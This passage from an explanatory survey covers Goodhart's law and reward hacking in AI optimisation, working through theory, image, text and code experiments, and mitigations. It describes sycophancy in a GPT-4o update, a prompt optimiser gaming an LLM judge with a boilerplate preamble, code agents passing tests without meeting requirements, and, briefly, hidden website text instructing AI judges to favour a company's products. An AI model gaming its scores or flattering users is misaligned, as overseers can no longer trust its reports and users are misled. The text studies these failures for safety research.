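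Kwa and colleagues' own counterexample shows how fragile that assumption is. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scoring error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose quality is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Its average size is never larger than in the independent case, where quality rises without limit.

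Yet here quality stops rising. A score above 10 is far more likely to come from an ordinary output with a very large error, which happens about once in two million outputs, than from an exactly scored output with a quality above 10, which happens about once in 10²³. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0, but it is actually 1, because outputs near the top of the noisy range need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score. Their point still stands, since making the score *more* accurate for excellent outputs has removed almost all of the benefit of strong selection.

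Gui and colleagues prove that if scoring errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on quality, best-of-n converges to the quality level with the noisiest scores. If the worst outputs have the noisiest scores, best-of-n with enough samples does worse than picking at random. In their simulations of this case, the decline was visible within 512 samples in four of six settings. It occurred in one of those four even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

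The pattern is plausible for answers that are simply right or wrong. Correct solutions to a problem may resemble each other, while wrong ones vary from obvious nonsense to convincing mistakes. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Let correct answers have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones μ_w and σ_w. If both are normal, with μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, accuracy first rises and then falls. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

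n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Suppose the scores of correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of incorrect answers average 0. If the incorrect scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is about 3,000, but if it is 1.5, n* is about 7. A modest difference in spread therefore determines whether a developer ever sees the problem. The formula gives only the rough scale of the best n.

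Dependence can also do damage that is easy to spot. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow quality and error to be correlated while keeping both normal. The factor k then becomes

k = (Var(Q) + Cov(Q, Z)) / Var(S).

If good outputs tend to be underrated by more than their extra quality, k is negative and optimisation lowers quality from the start. But because k is the same at every score, a sample of ordinary outputs would already show that higher scores go with lower quality. The dangerous cases are those in which the relationship between score and quality changes near the highest scores, because such a sample could miss the change.

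### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify the outcomes by what happens to average quality as the cut-off on the score keeps rising:

| Form | Average quality | An error that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Rises towards its maximum, although score and quality become uncorrelated among the top outputs | Normal and independent |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Heavy-tailed and independent |
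| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Normal, with the noisiest scores on the worst outputs |

In the benign case, the correlation disappears because outputs above a very high cut-off all have similar scores, and the remaining differences in score are only weakly related to quality. A falling correlation is therefore not a reason to stop optimising.

In an earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) define "weak" and "strong" differently. They call the effect weak when the correlation between score and quality among top outputs is near zero, and strong when it is negative. In their example of the weak form, errors are exponentially distributed, on the border between light and heavy tails, and quality levels off. With power-law errors, quality rises and then returns to average. They call this strong, but it is weak under the later definitions.

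They also prove that quality can fall without limit, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every quality level. In their example, worse outputs have heavier-tailed errors, so the highest scores increasingly come from the worst outputs.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. It also argues that the conditions for a better outcome are narrow and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems support this second claim better than the first, because they describe what follows from particular distributions of error but do not establish how common those distributions are. Declines under best-of-n were rare in Gui and colleagues' tests on real reward models, but those tests used at most a few hundred samples per problem, which is mild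 compared with the optimisation that worries Maier and colleagues.

### Four ways a proxy stops working

The distributions describe the errors but not where they come from. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the noise in the first table, and it affects every inexact score. The best-scoring of 100 summaries is probably good, but the reward model probably also overrated it by chance.

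*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those on which the score was accurate. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model is trained on answers of moderate length, and the longer ones are better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the score is too simple to capture the relationship everywhere, as when a straight line approximates a curve. In the other, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, for instance if a judge model can read only the first 2,000 words of an answer. Gao and colleagues expected extremal errors to be the main reason their gold scores fell. The theorem about omitted attributes describes a similar failure.

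*Causal* Goodhart involves changing a feature that is associated with quality but does not produce it. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer because they contain more facts. The longer of two ordinary answers will then often be the more informative one, but telling the model to write longer answers may only add padding. A feature that helps in choosing between existing outputs may therefore be useless as an instruction for making new ones.

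In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the score. A company might put hidden text on its website that instructs AI judges to give high ratings to any answer that recommends its products. The agent could also be the model being trained, if it has learned to pursue high scores and works out what its judge rewards. Gao and colleagues left this mechanism out in 2022 because their models were not capable enough to use such strategies. They warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of using them.

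These mechanisms often occur together. A very long answer might get the highest score because of noise, because the reward model has never seen one like it, and because padding resembles detail.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A stricter approach is to require a score that can never mislead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares *policies*, which are rules giving the probability of each action in each situation. For a text generator, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The paper calls two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

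A pair of reward functions is unhackable in two uninteresting cases. Either one of them is *trivial*, which means that it gives every policy the same value, or the two are *equivalent*, which means that they rank all the policies identically. The main theorem shows that these are the only cases if the set of policies contains an open set.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and rewards depend only on the current state and action. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that one's. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies whose proxy reward is within some small distance of the maximum. The theorem therefore still applies when policies with low proxy reward are excluded.

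Three programs are enough to show how demanding this is:

| Program | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks the programs in the correct order. Suppose one model always writes B, while another writes C 60% of the time and A otherwise. The first has an average quality of 0.5 and an average score of 0.9, and the second averages 0.6 on both. The first model scores higher even though the user would prefer the second, so the proxy is hackable with respect to true quality. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy would have to equal true quality multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

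But this proxy is an excellent target, because best-of-n always returns the best program it has drawn, and a model trained to maximise the average score ends up always writing C. The theorem guarantees only that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies. Optimisation may never encounter it, and if it does, the reversal may be small or may not remain at the end. The definition also treats both directions alike, so a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward counts as a reversal even if optimising the proxy would never lead to it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an AI that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

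Limiting the choice of policies can make a proxy reward unhackable. For example, a robot that either cleans or ignores each of three equally important rooms has eight fixed plans. On those plans, a reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only one is not. Skalse and colleagues proved that some non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that, if we represent each policy as a point by how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line.

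*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, under which hacking means that optimisation leaves true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This makes a useful guarantee possible. Let r be the correlation between score and quality on the base generator's outputs, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

quality gain ≥ (1/r) · ( score gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of p/p₀ − 1 over outputs from the optimised distribution p. KL uses the logarithm of p/p₀, so it allows optimisation to make a very rare output common with a relatively small penalty. χ² prevents this because it uses the ratio itself, which makes the penalty for such a change extremely large.

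For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement up to about n = 50, and a correlation of 0.5 only up to n = 5. For larger n, quality may still improve, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee it.

### What to check before optimising

A high correlation between score and quality on ordinary outputs suggests that mild selection is safe, but it is little evidence about strong selection. In the power-law example, the correlation is 0.76. Normal errors with the same variance would give the same correlation, but quality would keep rising as selection gets stronger instead of returning to average.

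El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the correlation between the measure and the true goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. These are rough figures for an unfavourable kind of error. The researchers also simulated choosing between 100,000 recommendation algorithms, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the recommended content was and had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, whereas the best available algorithm scored 56,539.

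A better check uses the outputs that optimisation would select. With best-of-64, half of the chosen outputs come from roughly the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues propose collecting trusted quality labels and comparing the average quality of the top-scoring outputs with that of all outputs. If the top group is worse, the developer uses half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test whether that limit helps.

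The test covered 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. The few failures in the top group were all in code generation. The paper's statistic reliably predicted where a limit on n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. On these data, the usual measure was therefore more informative than it would be in the worst case the theory allows.

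In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one model saw both the problem and the answers, results were best when it picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, and they did not clearly decline when it picked from more. When the same model saw only the answers, accuracy peaked when it picked from 4 and was six percentage points lower when it picked from all 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest were then worse on average than a random answer.

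Trusted labels are often expensive. Yano and colleagues suggest estimating n* without them, by fitting two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores and treating the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. This fails if the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, because the method would then treat wrong answers as correct and correct answers as wrong.

Such checks cover only the outputs examined, so they can miss rare errors, as the comparison of CLIPScore with human ratings did. Training can also cause a generator to often produce outputs that the base generator would almost never have produced, so people would have had little chance to label them.

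## Failures seen in images, text and code

Image generators give the clearest view of what happens when a real score is the only target, because anyone can look at the results. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, an open image model, on one score at a time. They chose three scores of different kinds:

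- **HPS** is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which pictures people prefer.
- **GDino** is an object detector, which checks whether the objects named in the prompt are in the picture.
- **ORM** is a language model that can read images, fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

They also trained on HPS and GDino together. Over about 3,000 training steps, they tracked eight quality measures, most of them only as checks.

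| Score used for training | Measures that rose | Measures that fell | Change in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and a separate aesthetic score | Correct objects, match to the prompt | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| GDino or ORM | The score itself | Human preference, aesthetics, technical image quality | Simple scenes centred on the named objects |

Training on each score made the pictures more attractive or made them contain more of the requested objects, but it also made them worse in ways that the score did not measure. Results on three general-purpose checks did not rise consistently under any of the scores. With HPS alone, the measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with GDino made the gains steadier and more moderate, but the colours were still unrealistic.

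### Distorted objects under every score

Whichever score the researchers used, the pictures contained flaws that Hong and colleagues call artifacts, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To learn why training did not remove them, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each made up of one that people had labelled as free of artifacts and one that contained them. They checked which picture each score rated higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

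| Score | Higher for the clean picture | Tie | Higher for the distorted picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (general quality) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
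| Hong and colleagues' artifact detector | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing would get 50%, and the scores close to that level have different weaknesses. HPS always scores one picture higher, but almost half the time it picks the distorted one. GDino usually scores the two equally, and when it doesn't, it is right 78% of the time. It still counts a bear-headed person as a person and a bear, so training on GDino doesn't teach the model to separate them. MANIQA is a worse target than either because it usually rewards the distortion.

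The artifact detector is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers a yes-or-no question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is

P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where the probabilities are those the model gives to the two answers. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question by showing a language model the pictures that the detector had misjudged and asking for a better version. This took only about 200 labelled pictures. The paper does not state whether the 202 test pairs were separate from them, so the 80% may be too high.

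Hong and colleagues then added the detector to each training score and tested the models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture, and 70% of the total score is for consistency with the prompt, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics. Janus-Pro comes in two sizes, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

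| Training score | 1B | 1B with detector | 7B | 7B with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | | 0.469 | |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| GDino | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

Training the smaller model on a single flawed score improved it by 18% to 33%, and its realism rating rose each time. On this measure, users were better off with the trained model despite its distorted objects. The larger model started from a higher level and gained less. Training it on HPS raised its aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and its total fell. Adding the detector raised realism to 0.661, well above the untrained model's, but reduced the aesthetic rating to 0.582.

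GPT-4o's ratings are also a proxy. If they miss distorted limbs as often as the other scores do, WISE overstates the benefit of training without the detector.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreements between measures when they trained an image generator on CLIP similarity alone. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, and two predictors of human preference had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the two predictors were down 2.8% and 4.4%. About half of the increase in similarity therefore came with almost no drop in predicted human preference, which fits the idea that mild optimisation is safer.

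It is less clear that the pictures were worse at step 400. A third measure, ICT, had risen by 6.2%. In a separate test, ICT correctly predicted 87.6% of people's choices between pictures, and the predictor that fell by 4.4% correctly predicted 88.5%. So two predictors with similar accuracy moved in opposite directions during the same training run. CLIP correctly predicted only 60.3% of the choices.

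### When lettering takes over the picture

People can settle such disagreements. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge pictures from FLUX.1, an image generator trained to write legible text. A typical prompt was for a motorway billboard that reads "gas next exit 2 miles". The training score measured how accurately a text-recognition program could read the requested words.

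The researchers compared four versions of FLUX.1. One was untrained, and two came from different stages of training with Flow-GRPO, an existing reinforcement learning method. The fourth was trained with their own method, GDRO, which learns from groups of pictures generated and scored in advance. For each of 20 prompts, participants chose the best of the four pictures on three criteria, or declared a tie between the trained versions.

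| Version | Text-recognition score | Most accurate text | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained versions | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Training did improve the text, since participants almost never judged the untrained model's text the most accurate. But they could rarely see a difference between text that scored 0.87 and text that scored 0.95. By that stage, Flow-GRPO was mostly making the words easier for the program to read. In one example, GDRO produced the correct words at a slant and scored 0.50. Flow-GRPO made the lettering large and upright and scored 1.0, but the words dominated the picture and other details disappeared. In another example, a giant banner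 replaced the map entirely.

GDRO and the earlier Flow-GRPO version had the same score, yet participants chose GDRO's pictures for quality almost twice as often. The damage therefore depends on how the optimiser raises the score as well as how high the score gets. This was a small study by the developers of one of the methods. GDRO was also affected, as a combined measure of legibility and picture quality eventually stopped improving.

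Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. Flow-GRPO raised the score from 0.62 to 0.89, but the pictures came to look almost like flat drawings. A separate model's rating of how well the pictures matched their prompts still kept rising. GenEval prompts are as short as "A photo of two trains", so a picture can lose its background and texture and still match its prompt.

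### Length and flattery

In text, the equivalents of saturated colours and oversized letters are length and agreement with the reader. Readers often prefer a fuller answer, or one that agrees with them, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward both traits. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, these traits are prominent because they are easy to detect, and so survive when many preferences are reduced to a single number, and because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

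Wahi points out that every form of optimisation can exploit a score that favours length. Training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordiest samples, and prompt revision can add an instruction to elaborate.

A weak preference is enough to cause a strong effect. Suppose two answers are equally good in other respects, but one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable answer gets a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the base generator writes the two answers equally often, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 changes their odds to

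e^(0.41/0.1) ≈ 58 to 1.

The model now agrees with the user 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the other answer.

The best-known case of flattery is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI was concerned about users' mental health and emotional dependence, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

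OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). On 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as writing that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said the ratings were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

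*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the update's release, users responded well to it in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. If people like being flattered, a test that records whether they like the answers will favour a flattering model. The A/B tests used different conversations from the training, but they could easily have had the same bias.

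The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. The other changes included updates to memory and fresher data. No published experiment tests the changes separately.

### A prompt that learned the judge's vocabulary

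An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reviewed contracts for breaches of company policy. An AI agent decided whether each clause had a defect, quoted the relevant words and explained its reasoning. A second model judged whether the explanation agreed with a human reviewer's. An automatic procedure then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores.

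The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser produced a prompt instructing the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

Part of the increase may have corrected earlier unfair scoring. Wahi reports that the judge had also failed a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so 23.1% was probably too low. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the sets of clauses with scored explanations had at most 19 cases each and Wahi ran each test only once. If both percentages come from one of these sets, they must be shares of different numbers of cases, since 23.1% requires 13 and 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15. The main finding does not depend on the exact figures, because the agent found defects no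 more precisely than before.

Anyone who read the new prompt could see the boilerplate preamble, whereas a similar habit acquired through training would be harder to see because it would be spread across billions of parameters. But a reviewer who did not know about the judge's preferences might have taken the preamble for a sensible house style.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests cover only part of what a software project needs, though they seem more reliable than a judge's opinion because a program either produces the required result or doesn't. Developers usually submit changes as *pull requests*, which the project's maintainers review and either merge into the main code or send back.

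METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this gap in its *Research Update* (2025) on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and METR ran the original human developer's tests, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed all of them in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

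| Problem | In the 11 that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, which is what the tests were for, but it gave little indication of whether a submission met the other requirements. Four submissions are too few for firm conclusions, though. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, compared with 42 minutes across all 15. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task, so the agent's work would still have saved time if those rough estimates are right.

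A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI describes the benchmark in *SWE-bench Verified* as 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, checked by people for suitability, but now labels it "Flawed". Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

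Maintainers sometimes disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

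Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes became less serious with newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that failed to fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the rejections were for poor code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved code quality. Benchmark scores appeared to rise 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR counts only models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points and is not statistically significant.

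METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the present gap could be much smaller.

These experiments show what a test suite leaves out, and therefore what training a model only to pass tests would not reward. They do not show that such training *caused* the poor documentation and style. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, tests written for one particular change may also reject a valid solution that works differently. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests.

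*TestJack* (2026) looks for requirements that a benchmark's task descriptions state but its tests do not check, so they don't affect a model's score. It adds tests for them, and its instructions require each new test to correspond to both a stated requirement and a documented loophole in the original tests. This rule guards against inventing requirements, but it also means that the method can't add a test for the order of the customer list, which the user wanted but never mentioned.

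Approval by maintainers is an imperfect measure as well. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined accepted changes that coding agents had written to improve software performance. It measured 30 of them and found that 18 delivered the expected improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Many changes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they didn't show that the change had worked. A model trained to get its changes merged could learn to write convincing descriptions of speed-ups that don't exist.

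### Loss of variety

Optimisation can do harm, such as reducing diversity, even when the score rates every output correctly. Yan and Cheng list reduced diversity separately from reward hacking for image generators, and the distinction applies equally to text and code.

If p(y) is the probability of output y and S(y) is its score, the average score is the sum of p(y) · S(y) over all outputs. Moving probability from any output to a higher-scoring one increases this sum, so it is largest when the model produces only the highest-scoring output, or only outputs tied for the highest score. Variety is a property of a set of outputs, so a score computed separately for each output does not reward it.

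A difference too small for a user to notice can decide which output they receive. Suppose a generator draws two pictures of a harbour equally often, and they score 0.80 and 0.82. A user would be happy with either. Training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 raises the second picture's probability from 50% to 55%, and β = 0.01 raises it to 88%. Best-of-16 returns the first picture only if all 16 samples are copies of it, which happens once in 65,536 requests.

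We can measure the narrowing exactly in Wahi's example of five outputs, this time using true quality itself as the score. Let qₙ(y) be the probability that best-of-n returns output y. The chance that two separate requests return different outputs is then

1 − Σ qₙ(y)².

| n | Average true quality | Chance that two requests return different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 57% |
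| 8 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 1% |

The first few samples more than double quality and reduce variety only slightly, because they mostly remove the worthless output. Going from 8 to 32 samples adds only 0.10 to quality and removes almost all of the remaining variety. The scoring has no error here, so more accurate scoring would not prevent this loss.

The two problems can occur together. Hong and colleagues found that models trained on the GDino and ORM scores produced less diverse pictures, with simple scenes around the named objects. Those scores also failed to penalise distorted objects, so the experiment does not show how much diversity a perfect score would have preserved.

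A loss of variety may not matter to someone who needs only one picture. It matters more to a user who asks for four pictures and gets four near-copies, to one whose taste differs from that of the people who supplied the ratings, and to one who works out what they want by looking at alternatives. The user who asked for a cosy kitchen, for example, discovered that they disliked yellow light only when they saw it. If the highest-scoring kitchens all have yellow light, generating more of them won't show that user what they would have preferred.

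## Making the score harder to exploit and limiting the search

Developers using a flawed score can improve the score or optimise it less. A better score allows more optimisation before quality falls, but developers can only correct errors they or their methods can detect. Optimising less also limits the damage from errors nobody has noticed, but it gives up some of the improvement the score could have brought.

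### Combining several reward models

If a reward model's errors are accidents of its training, other reward models may not share them. Developers can therefore train several models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. The simplest combination is the average. A stricter rule takes the lowest score, so that an output has to do well with every model. A third rule lowers the average when the models disagree:

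cautious score = average − λ · standard deviation.

The table compares the three rules on invented scores from three reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − ½ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and good | 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Fools one model | 0.2, 0.3, 1.9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Padded, fools all three | 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
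| Unusual and excellent | 0.5, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Averaging the scores ranks the answer that one model overrates above the plain good one. Both cautious rules rank that answer last, but they also rank the padded answer above the excellent one, because the models' scores are similar for the padded answer and vary for the excellent one. Cautious rules therefore lose some of the best outputs, and they don't protect against an error that all the models share.

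Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors because they learn the same raters' biases. Wahi warns that even a varied panel of judges may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, which repeated optimisation can expose.

We can calculate how much a shared error matters. Suppose each model's score is Q + C + Zᵢ, where C is an error common to all the models and Zᵢ is the model's own. With K models, the error in the average score has variance

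Var(C) + Var(Z)/K.

In the earlier example with normal errors, quality and error both had variance 1, and best-of-100 achieved a true quality of 1.77, compared with 2.51 for a score with no error. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores of four models raises this to 2.24. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging four models raises it only to 1.97, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.05.

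Combining different kinds of score doesn't guarantee independence either. In Hong and colleagues' test on 202 pairs of clean and distorted pictures, the object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and the language-model judge did so in 149. Both must therefore have tied on at least 90 of the same pairs, where no combination of the two scores could have identified the clean picture. A detector built to find distortions did much better. Wahi recommends testing whether an exploit that fools one judge also fools the others, since agreement within a panel may only mean that its members share a bias.

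### Judging what the optimiser finds

People usually judge ordinary outputs before optimisation begins, so the reward model learns little about the unusual outputs that optimisation later favours. Developers can instead optimise for a while, ask people to judge the results, retrain the reward model on those judgements and repeat.

Wahi's example of five outputs shows why this helps. Score A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. A sample of 20 outputs from the base generator has less than a 10% chance of including e, while 20 outputs chosen by best-of-100 would include, on average, about 12 copies of d and 8 of e. If people's judgements then correct those two scores, best-of-100 almost always returns c, and average quality rises from 0.29 to 0.90.

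A real generator has many more outputs, so correcting one error may just lead the next round of optimisation to another. Gao and colleagues' formula also implies that each additional round brings less improvement. The method mainly takes up people's time rather than reducing quality, but their judgements have to be sound. If raters like flattery, asking them to judge more flattering answers will reinforce the error.

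Developers also need some judgements that they never use for optimisation. Wahi points out that even the overall result of a held-out test leaks information if developers keep using it to choose between versions, so he suggests keeping a final test set that nobody has consulted. He also describes *canaries*, test cases whose recorded answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives the recorded answer may have gained access to the answer key, although a coincidence or a bug could also cause this.

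### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) introduces *caution*, a method for best-of-n that needs neither several reward models nor new human judgements. In reinforcement learning, a "curiosity" bonus encourages an agent to explore situations that a neural network predicts badly. Caution reverses this by subtracting points for poor prediction.

Before a reward model scores an answer, it converts the answer into a list of internal numbers, T(x, y). Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network P to predict those numbers on ordinary answers from the base generator. The prediction should be accurate for familiar kinds of answer and poor for strange ones, so the method chooses the answer with the highest value of

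S(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

They tested it on problems with known answers, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best n, n = 512 | MATH-500: best n, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best n, n = 512 |
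|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The combination removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most predictable answer worked better. Part of the benefit of caution there must therefore come from relying less on a poor score rather than from correcting it.

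Giving the penalty more weight also helped on GSM8K, where accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a 20% weight and 81.0% with an 80% weight. Choosing the weight requires some trusted answers. When the predictor learned to match a random network instead of the reward model's internal numbers, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, so how well the penalty works depends on which features it measures.

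Yu and colleagues also prove that caution outperforms ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting where quality is a linear function of the output. Their experiments all use problems with a correct answer, which a typical response may well contain. For a joke or a story, the most predictable candidate might be the dullest, so caution could do much more harm.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

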